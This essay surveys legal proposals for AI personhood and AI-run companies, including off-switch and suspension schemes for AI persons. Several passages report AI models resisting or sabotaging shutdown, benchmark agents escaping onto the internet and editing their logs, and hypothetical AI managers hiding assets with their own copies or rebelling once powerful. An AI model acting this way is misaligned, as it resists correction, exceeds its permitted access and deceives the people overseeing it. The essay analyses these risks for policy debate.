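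Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and they take no firm position on votes. Withholding the right to self-copy avoids much of the trouble that Shulman and Bostrom foresaw. But their model treats all AIs as one player, whereas a real contract needs a particular party, and Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI from another.

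### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant, a version of Anthropic's Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

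Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI's act to a responsible human, much as banking rules tie a payment to a customer. Thick identity picks out the set of AI entities that share goals and act on them together, which might be one instance, a thousand instances or a mixture of several companies' models. A victim needs thin identity to sue a careless owner. But even careful owners cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to deter the agents as well. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage.

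Their example of deterrence aimed at the wrong target is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her money before a court can take it, and punishing one twin will deter neither. The law should treat the twins as two agents if they are indifferent to each other, and as one if they share their goals.

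Copies of an AI could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that having other copies can affect a model's behavior, but a court could not infer from it whether two particular instances shared a goal.

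### How an A-corp works

Arbel and colleagues would avoid the problem by having the law deal with "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which are companies that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

To set up an AI-run company, the human owners disclose their identities, register the company and give it some assets. They then give an AI manager a digital certificate with a private key, a secret code that lets it sign for the company. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as letting one instance view network settings but not change them, or letting another spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks each signature against a public registry, as a browser checks a website's certificate, and refuses any request the AI isn't permitted to make.

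Whatever an AI does with a valid signature counts as the company's act. The company cannot argue that a junior agent exceeded its authority, because the law doesn't recognise any agent below the company. If the company causes harm, the victim can sue it, and a court can seize its assets, including the money that pays for its computing power.

The registry provides thin identity by linking each signature to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through incentives. An AI needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and a manager that gives its key to an AI with different goals may lose all its resources. Suppose the manager has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another instance of the same model, which has to book one to Copenhagen, offers to help. The manager might let it compare taxi prices at first, and give it wider permissions once it had proved reliable.

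Some managers will make mistakes, and other AIs will spend their companies' money on other projects. Those companies will eventually run out of computing power and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be those whose controlling AIs share goals, so that each company responds to a fine as one agent would and nobody has to work out how many minds it contains.

Ordinary companies make this plausible, although many survive for years with managers who enrich themselves. Coherence also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Competition favours companies that stay solvent, but they need to obey the law to do so only if courts catch enough violations and make them pay enough for each one.

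The A-corp is a good example of the practical bundle of rights and responsibilities that Leibo and colleagues have in mind. Courts could fine an A-corp without anyone having to decide whether its AIs are conscious. Legislatures would probably have to create this kind of company, because American courts since 1809 have given inconsistent reasons for treating artificial entities as persons, and those reasons offer little support for AI personhood. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through software, though Tennessee has since excluded software from its definition of a person. Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons, and Missouri's proposed ban on AI managers would block A-corps altogether.

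Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs that act in public to do so through an A-corp. Businesses might insist on dealing only with registered AIs, but pedestrians have no such choice about the AI-driven cars that could hit them.

### A judgment for $40,000

Suppose an A-corp has $100,000 in assets, including $25,000 it gained from an act that harmed someone, and it owes the victim $40,000 in damages. If the assets are still in the company when the court collects the damages, the company is left with $60,000. It would have had $75,000 without the harmful act, so it is $15,000 worse off, which gives its AIs a reason to be more careful.

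Now suppose that the manager expects the lawsuit and, like Anna, gives money away before the court can take it. It moves $90,000 of the company's money to copies of itself outside the company. The court can take only the remaining $10,000, so the victim goes without the other $30,000. The company is bankrupt, but if the manager's goals are shared by the copies, the copies can pursue them with $90,000. That is $15,000 more than they would have had if the company had never harmed anyone.

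Courts can already reverse transfers that debtors make to escape their creditors, and an A-corp's signed records would show where the money went. Copies without an A-corp could not legally own the money, so they would need a human or another company to hold it for them. A court could then order the holder to pay the missing $30,000. This remedy fails if the copies spend the money before the victim sues, or hide it in a country that does not enforce American judgments.

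The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime. He also worried that the companies would move to wherever regulation was weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can control access to American markets and computing power. This would help only if most large sellers of computing power had to check whom they were selling to.

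### The liability shield

The human owners might also escape paying. Arbel and colleagues would give them limited liability, so they would normally lose only what they had invested. If somebody operated a delivery drone through an A-corp with $1,000, and the drone caused a pedestrian $40,000 of injuries, the pedestrian might recover only $1,000. Cody Maynard and other sponsors of exclusion laws fear a similar outcome.

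Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can make owners pay a company's debts themselves ("piercing the veil") if the owners gave it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners who order a wrongful act are liable in any case, as are people who negligently create a harmful system. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

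Veil piercing may be too unreliable for this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian. The man behind the taxi company had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable. Dividing AI agents among even ten thousand companies could be much easier.

A capital requirement would protect victims better, though Arbel and colleagues do not propose a minimum. If every A-corp that flew drones had to hold $100,000 in capital or equivalent insurance, the injured pedestrian could recover her $40,000 without proving anything about how the owner ran the company. The amount would have to depend on the possible harm, since an A-corp that manages a chemical plant can do far more damage than one that writes newsletters.

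### Fear, rebellion and gradual loss of control

Some critics will object that fines cannot deter something that feels neither fear nor pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI only has to change its behaviour when the costs change, and they have built an online simulation in which language models respond to shifting legal penalties. They are right that deterrence doesn't require feelings, but the simulation is weak evidence about how well real fines would work, because responding to a simulated penalty is easier than allowing for a fine that might come two years later.

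A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to rebel, and that an A-corp would help it earn the money to become that powerful. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and seize an A-corp's wealth, that steady legal earnings make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to resist a rebel. Visible wealth is safer than hidden wealth, but courts can seize it only while the state is stronger than the company, and the worry is about what happens once it no longer is. Other A-corps may not resist if most of them run on copies of the same few models and share the rebel's goals.

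Salib and Goldstein's proposed duties seem more useful, because they would apply earlier. They would bar AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. Penalties would be based on how much power an AI could gain from a violation.

Even without a rebellion, successful A-corps might gradually come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that a few AI companies might otherwise collect the same profits, and that governments could tax A-corps and give the money to humans, who would still have the vote. This is a fair answer about wealth but a weaker one about power, because voters may find it hard to tax or restrict companies that the whole economy depends on, and those companies could spend some of their profits on politics.

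### Whose interests a company protects

The case law on companies' rights is a poor basis for arguing for AI personhood, though the Institute for Family Studies sees it as a possible one. American courts usually gave companies constitutional rights because their human members already had them, as the law professor Adam Winkler describes in *We the Corporations*. In *Citizens United* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court protected companies' political spending by treating companies as "associations of citizens". An AI is not an association of people with rights. A brain emulation might have a better claim, as the continuation of a human who had them.

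An A-corp's human owners might claim that *Citizens United* protects their company's political spending, which would make it harder to keep A-corps' wealth out of elections.

The AIs running the company would gain much less. They could not earn wages, because they would have no legal identity in which to hold money. The company might let them use some of its assets for their own goals. If somebody deliberately damaged an instance, any claim for compensation would belong to the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all the assets as dividends and close the company, and that a state could dissolve it.

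This also weakens the safety argument. In Salib and Goldstein's game, AIs have a reason to stay peaceful because they keep what they earn. If an owner can take everything, an AI has much less to lose by rebelling. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might choose to let their AIs spend a share of the profits. Some probably would, but the AIs would have no right to the money.

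Salib and Goldstein argue that economic rights could serve conscious AIs better than welfare laws, because AIs may know their own interests better than humans do. That argument requires AIs to hold the rights themselves. In an A-corp, the company holds the rights, and its owner could delete the AI manager without breaking any rule that Arbel and colleagues propose.

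## Fundamental rights for AI persons and the power to switch them off

An AI that runs a company depends on that company, which the owners or the state can dissolve. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that some future AI systems may need a more secure status, if they are advanced enough and distinct enough to count as individuals. The law can abolish a corporate person but not a natural one, so they think the state should recognise an AI that met the criteria for personhood as a natural person.

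Their main concern is that the law will stop making sense. The law divides everything into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. When an object causes harm, courts look for a subject to hold responsible, such as a dog's owner or a car's manufacturer. This works as long as somebody controls the object and can predict what it will do. It would work badly if a widow wanted to marry, set free or name in her will a robot that had lived with her for twenty years, because the law doesn't let anyone do these things with an object. Judges might make exceptions, but these could contradict one another, and so could the laws of different states. For example, a robot that was a person in one state would become property in Utah, which has an exclusion law.

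Inheritance doesn't require natural personhood, since Americans can already leave money in trust for a pet. Securely protecting an AI from deletion would be harder without that status. A state that recognised an AI as a natural person would give it a legal identity, an official record like the one that runs from a human's birth certificate to their death certificate. For humans, legal identity brings access to the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery. An AI with something like a right to life might be very hard to switch off, which worries many people who work on AI safety.

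### Who would qualify

Alexander and Simon respond to this worry in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, published in October 2026. They don't advocate building AI persons, and they accept that a ban on developing them may be the best plan. Their own proposal is a "Plan B" in case somebody builds one anyway. They suggest six criteria for natural personhood and leave lawmakers to decide which of them are necessary:

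- reasoning, which includes thinking about what one ought to do as well as solving problems
- autonomy, which includes being able to take responsibility for one's decisions
- a persistent identity, without which nobody could hold the AI to a promise or blame it for something it did last year
- sentience or consciousness
- a robust inclination to act morally
- the ability to make and keep promises

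They judge that current language models do not meet these criteria. Persistent identity is a clear obstacle, because one model runs as billions of brief, overlapping instances. A persona that behaves consistently across many instances is still not one lasting individual that a court could hold responsible. Identity would be easier to establish for a robot whose own hardware held its long-term memory, did all its thinking and served no other system, especially if nobody could back it up. Developers could probably avoid AI rights by building systems without these features, for example by erasing a robot's memory every night.

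The moral criterion creates a different problem. A human murderer is still a person, but Alexander and Simon suggest that if nobody could align an AI with human values, it would probably not qualify as one, so the law would not protect it from being switched off. A government that wanted to delete an inconvenient AI could then argue that it had never been a person. To prevent this, the law would have to give an AI a fair hearing on whether it was a person as well as on the danger it posed.

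### Switching off without deleting

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* proposes that AI persons would have a right to continuity of existence, much as humans have a right to life. This right would protect an AI from permanent deletion and entitle it to keep its persistent state and a single, unified identity. Alexander and Simon treat the right as a working hypothesis but sketch several arguments for it. One, adapted from Rawls, is that people choosing rules for a society without knowing whether they would be humans or AIs would probably want such a right.

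A kill-switch would violate the right by destroying the AI. An off-switch would only suspend it, saving its weights and state so that it could later resume where it stopped. Suspension limits an AI's liberty, meaning its freedom to be active in the world, but the law often lets governments limit people's liberty by jailing them before trial, quarantining them when they have infectious diseases, or committing them to hospital if mental illness makes them dangerous. Suspension is milder than these in one respect, because a detained human lives through the detention and grows older, whereas a suspended AI experiences nothing.

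Human rights courts also generally require governments to use the least restrictive means that will work. If pausing an AI is enough to keep people safe, the government would not be allowed to delete it. Alexander and Simon would allow deletion only as a possible punishment after a criminal trial, under the same standards as the death penalty.

Under their system, a specialised AI without personhood would monitor AI persons and suspend any that showed signs of danger. They suggest using Scientist AI, a proposed system that would be very good at solving problems but have few goals of its own and little power to act. This first step resembles quarantine, where officials act quickly and review the case afterwards. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the AI or keep it switched off, as review boards do in civil commitment. A suspended AI cannot speak for itself,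 so a representative it had chosen in advance would argue its case. If it hadn't chosen anyone, the board would appoint a representative. The AI could appeal, and the board would regularly review any long suspension.

AI persons would also have to report themselves if they noticed that they were developing dangerous goals. This duty is hard to reconcile with the right to remain silent, which Alexander and Simon count among the procedural rights. Humans have no general duty to tell the police about their violent thoughts.

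### One suspended system

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They weigh the person's interest, the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing because he could have one afterwards.

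Suppose an AI person schedules deliveries for a group of hospitals. A monitor finds that it has been collecting passwords it doesn't seem to need, and suspends the AI.

The longer a suspension lasts, the stronger the AI's interest in avoiding it. After three days the AI has lost very little, but after ten years the hospitals have replaced it and newer systems have made its skills worthless. Alexander and Simon's claim that a suspended AI gives up no future opportunities is therefore plausible only for short suspensions.

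The risk of error could be high even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose there are 100,000 AI persons, and 100 of them are dangerous. The monitor catches 99 of those and wrongly suspends 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, or 1 per cent. Of the 1,098 AIs it suspends, 91 per cent are safe. A hearing would therefore be very valuable. The representative might show, for example, that the hospitals were changing their software and had asked the AI to collect the passwords.

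The government wants to prevent deaths and limit the cost of hearings. A hearing before the suspension would give a dangerous AI time to use the passwords or copy itself elsewhere. A court would probably let the government suspend the AI first, as long as a hearing followed within days.

Keeping the AI switched off would be harder to justify. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit someone indefinitely to a mental hospital. After the monitor's alarm, the chance that the AI is dangerous is only 9 per cent, so without better evidence the board would have to release it. Courts have sometimes allowed detention based on predictions. In 1997, for instance, the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that let the state confine sex offenders after their sentences if it judged them likely to offend again. But Alexander and Simon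 expect prediction to be perhaps the most controversial part of their system.

It also makes doubtful their central claim that an off-switch would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights as if they had none. The government could order all 1,098 AIs to stay off as a precaution if they had no rights, but if they had rights, the board would have to release some that might be dangerous. The claim could still be true if rights made AIs much more willing to cooperate, as Salib and Goldstein also hope, or if courts accepted weaker evidence against AIs than against humans. Alexander and Simon suggest that humans might deserve extra protection as a vulnerable class, which could support a lower standard of proof.

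### The safety case against AI rights

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, opposes giving AIs rights. He and Eric Elmoznino argued in *Science* in 2025 that an AI with the goal of preserving itself would try to make sure humans could never turn it off, and might try to control or eliminate them. They also argued that humans might need to shut down a whole class of systems, and that a right to survival would hinder this. The blog post *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* quotes both arguments. Landymore reports in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* that Bengio believes advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments.

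Those models have no legal rights, so the first argument mainly counts against training AIs to value their own survival. The second argument applies more directly to Alexander and Simon's proposal. If engineers found a dangerous flaw in a model that a million AI persons ran on, the government would need to suspend all of them at once. Quarantine law offers a precedent, since officials can confine everyone on a ship, but the government would then have to hold a million hearings.

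Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks it may be impossible to control an AI that believes it has rights. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed humans were imprisoning them unfairly.

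The agents had no legal rights when they broke out, so the incident shows the need for an off-switch more clearly than the danger of rights. But it is also a problem for Alexander and Simon, who hope that AIs will accept suspension if the law guarantees that they will wake up again. According to Suleyman, one agent was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". If agents will give up their own existence for a shared task, a promise of continuity gives them little reason to cooperate.

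Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported in November that Suleyman would change his position against AI rights if evidence of AI consciousness emerged, although Suleyman thinks building conscious AI would be reckless.

Other critics worry about how much power AI persons could gain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood at Davos in January 2026, according to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes his fear of highly successful corporations with no human behind them that lobby politicians and sue people. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose chairman, Max Tegmark, has said that granting robots rights would be the dumbest thing humans had ever done, and probably the last. Harari's example concerns corporate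 personhood, and a state could lawfully dissolve such a corporation, though it might lack the political strength.

Brakel adds that AI persons with free speech could flood public debate at almost no cost, and could challenge in court even a rule requiring companies to label AI-generated content. They could likewise challenge the law requiring off-switches before anyone had used one. A court might take the challenge seriously, because no state requires humans to carry a device that lets officials make them unconscious. Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11 per cent said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

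Bengio and Suleyman signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, about 900 other people and 313 organisations. It calls for powerful AI systems to have mechanisms that let human operators "promptly shut them down". Alexander and Simon's off-switch would satisfy this if humans, and not only the monitoring AI, could operate it. The declaration also opposes designing AI systems that deserve personhood, which is close to Alexander and Simon's Plan A. Its position differs from theirs on what to do if somebody builds such a system anyway, because it rules out legal personhood for any AI system, including one that deserves it.

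### Long suspensions, costs and copies

Alexander and Simon concede that suspending an AI forever would be equivalent to deleting it. They would require the government to justify continuing the suspension at each review, perhaps by showing that no new alignment technique could make the AI safe without harming its autonomy. The law might also require the government to fund research into such techniques. But if none were found, the AI could get a fair hearing every year for thirty years and remain suspended throughout. A reader commenting on *Debatable AI Persons*, an essay by Schwitzgebel, suggests that software minds might need a right to occasional access to hardware. This would stop a long suspension from becoming deletion in practice. Alexander and Simon also consider letting some quarantined AIs live in a virtual world, but they accept that this may be too risky if the AI could escape.

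The board could also order retraining, much as courts can order psychiatric treatment. An AI that cared mostly about its goals might fear this as much as deletion. Suppose an AI wants above all to protect a forest. If it expects retraining to make it indifferent to the forest, a guarantee that it will be switched back on gives it no reason to accept suspension.

Hearings could become expensive as the number of AI persons grew. If each cost $5,000, the 1,098 hearings in the example would cost about $5.5 million. With 100 million AI persons and the same error rates, the cost would be about $5.5 billion, not counting any annual reviews. A legislature that cut this budget would leave AIs in storage with nobody reviewing their cases.

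Storage is probably the smaller expense, partly because instances of one model can share a single copy of its weights. Alexander and Simon note that Anthropic already stores old models. In November 2025 the company committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, it also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, and gave models' efforts to avoid shutdown as one of its reasons. The commitment is voluntary and gives the models no legal right, so a model could not sue if Anthropic abandoned it. Anthropic also committed to storing only the weights, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's proposal would store the final state of every instance, and Alexander and Simon's suspension requires saving both weights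 and state.

It is also unclear who would hold the right when a model has many instances. Suppose a model has 1,000 instances and the monitor catches one stealing passwords. If the model is the person, suspending it means stopping 999 instances that have done nothing wrong. If each instance is a person, the government could suspend only that one, but the others might have the same flaw, and ending a conversation and discarding the instance's memory would amount to killing somebody. Alexander and Simon avoid this problem for now because they do not think current language models have the persistent identity that personhood requires, but it would return as soon as somebody copied a recognised AI person.

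### When nobody knows whether an AI is a person

A board can protect AI persons only if the state has already decided which AIs are persons. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers systems that might deserve the same moral consideration as humans or might be mere artifacts. He compares five ways of treating them and thinks all five have serious drawbacks.

Suppose there are 10,000 such systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of being a person. The table shows how many votes they would have under each option, and how many would have to be in danger before rescuers saved them instead of one human.

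| Option | Votes | Systems in danger |
|---|---|---|
| No rights | 0 | Humans always come first |
| Full rights | 10,000 | 2 |
| Animal-like rights | 0 | Humans always come first |
| Credence-weighted rights | 1,000 | 11 |
| Patchy rights | Probably 0 | Possibly no right to rescue |

Giving the systems no rights requires no sacrifice from humans, but if the systems are persons, their owners are committing the moral equivalent of slavery and murder. Full rights avoid that risk, but rescuers who could save either one human or two systems would have to let the human die, even though the systems are probably just artifacts. The systems could also acquire great wealth and political influence, and a right to live without close monitoring would make any dangerous goals much harder to detect.

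Rights like those animals have would forbid abusing AI systems for fun and require a good reason for deleting them. These rights would burden humans little, but only because people could sacrifice the systems whenever protecting them became inconvenient, so the arrangement would still be slavery if the systems are persons.

Under credence-weighted rights, a system with a 10 per cent chance of being a person gets a tenth of a person's moral weight, so 10,000 such systems count as 1,000 persons. If they all run on the same model, probably either all are persons or none is, so the state would either give 1,000 votes to artifacts or deny 9,000 votes to persons. Nobody could defend a figure of exactly 10 per cent, and making 90,000 more copies would raise the total weight to 10,000 persons. Weighted penalties can also leave theft profitable. If the penalty for stealing $1,000 from a human is $3,000,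 the penalty for stealing it from one of these systems would be $300, and the thief would keep $700.

Schwitzgebel thinks patchy rights might be the best of the five options. AI systems would have full rights in some areas and none in others, depending on how much each right mattered to them and how much it endangered humans. A state might protect them from assault and murder but deny them votes and reproduction. It could also pause or modify them more readily than it could detain a human, as long as officials followed a formal process. This resembles Alexander and Simon's scheme, but a state could adopt it without first deciding that the systems were persons. If they were persons, though, they would still be second-class citizens, and the limits on interfering with them would still create risks for humans. Schwitzgebel would therefore prefer that nobody create such systems unless truly necessary.

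Property rights are especially difficult. A system that owned nothing would depend entirely on other people's goodwill and could easily end up enslaved, while unlimited property could give it enormous power. Schwitzgebel suggests capping each system's income and wealth at a generous middle-class level. But even with a wealth cap of $500,000, 10,000 systems could hold $5 billion between them, and their owner could raise that total by making more copies.
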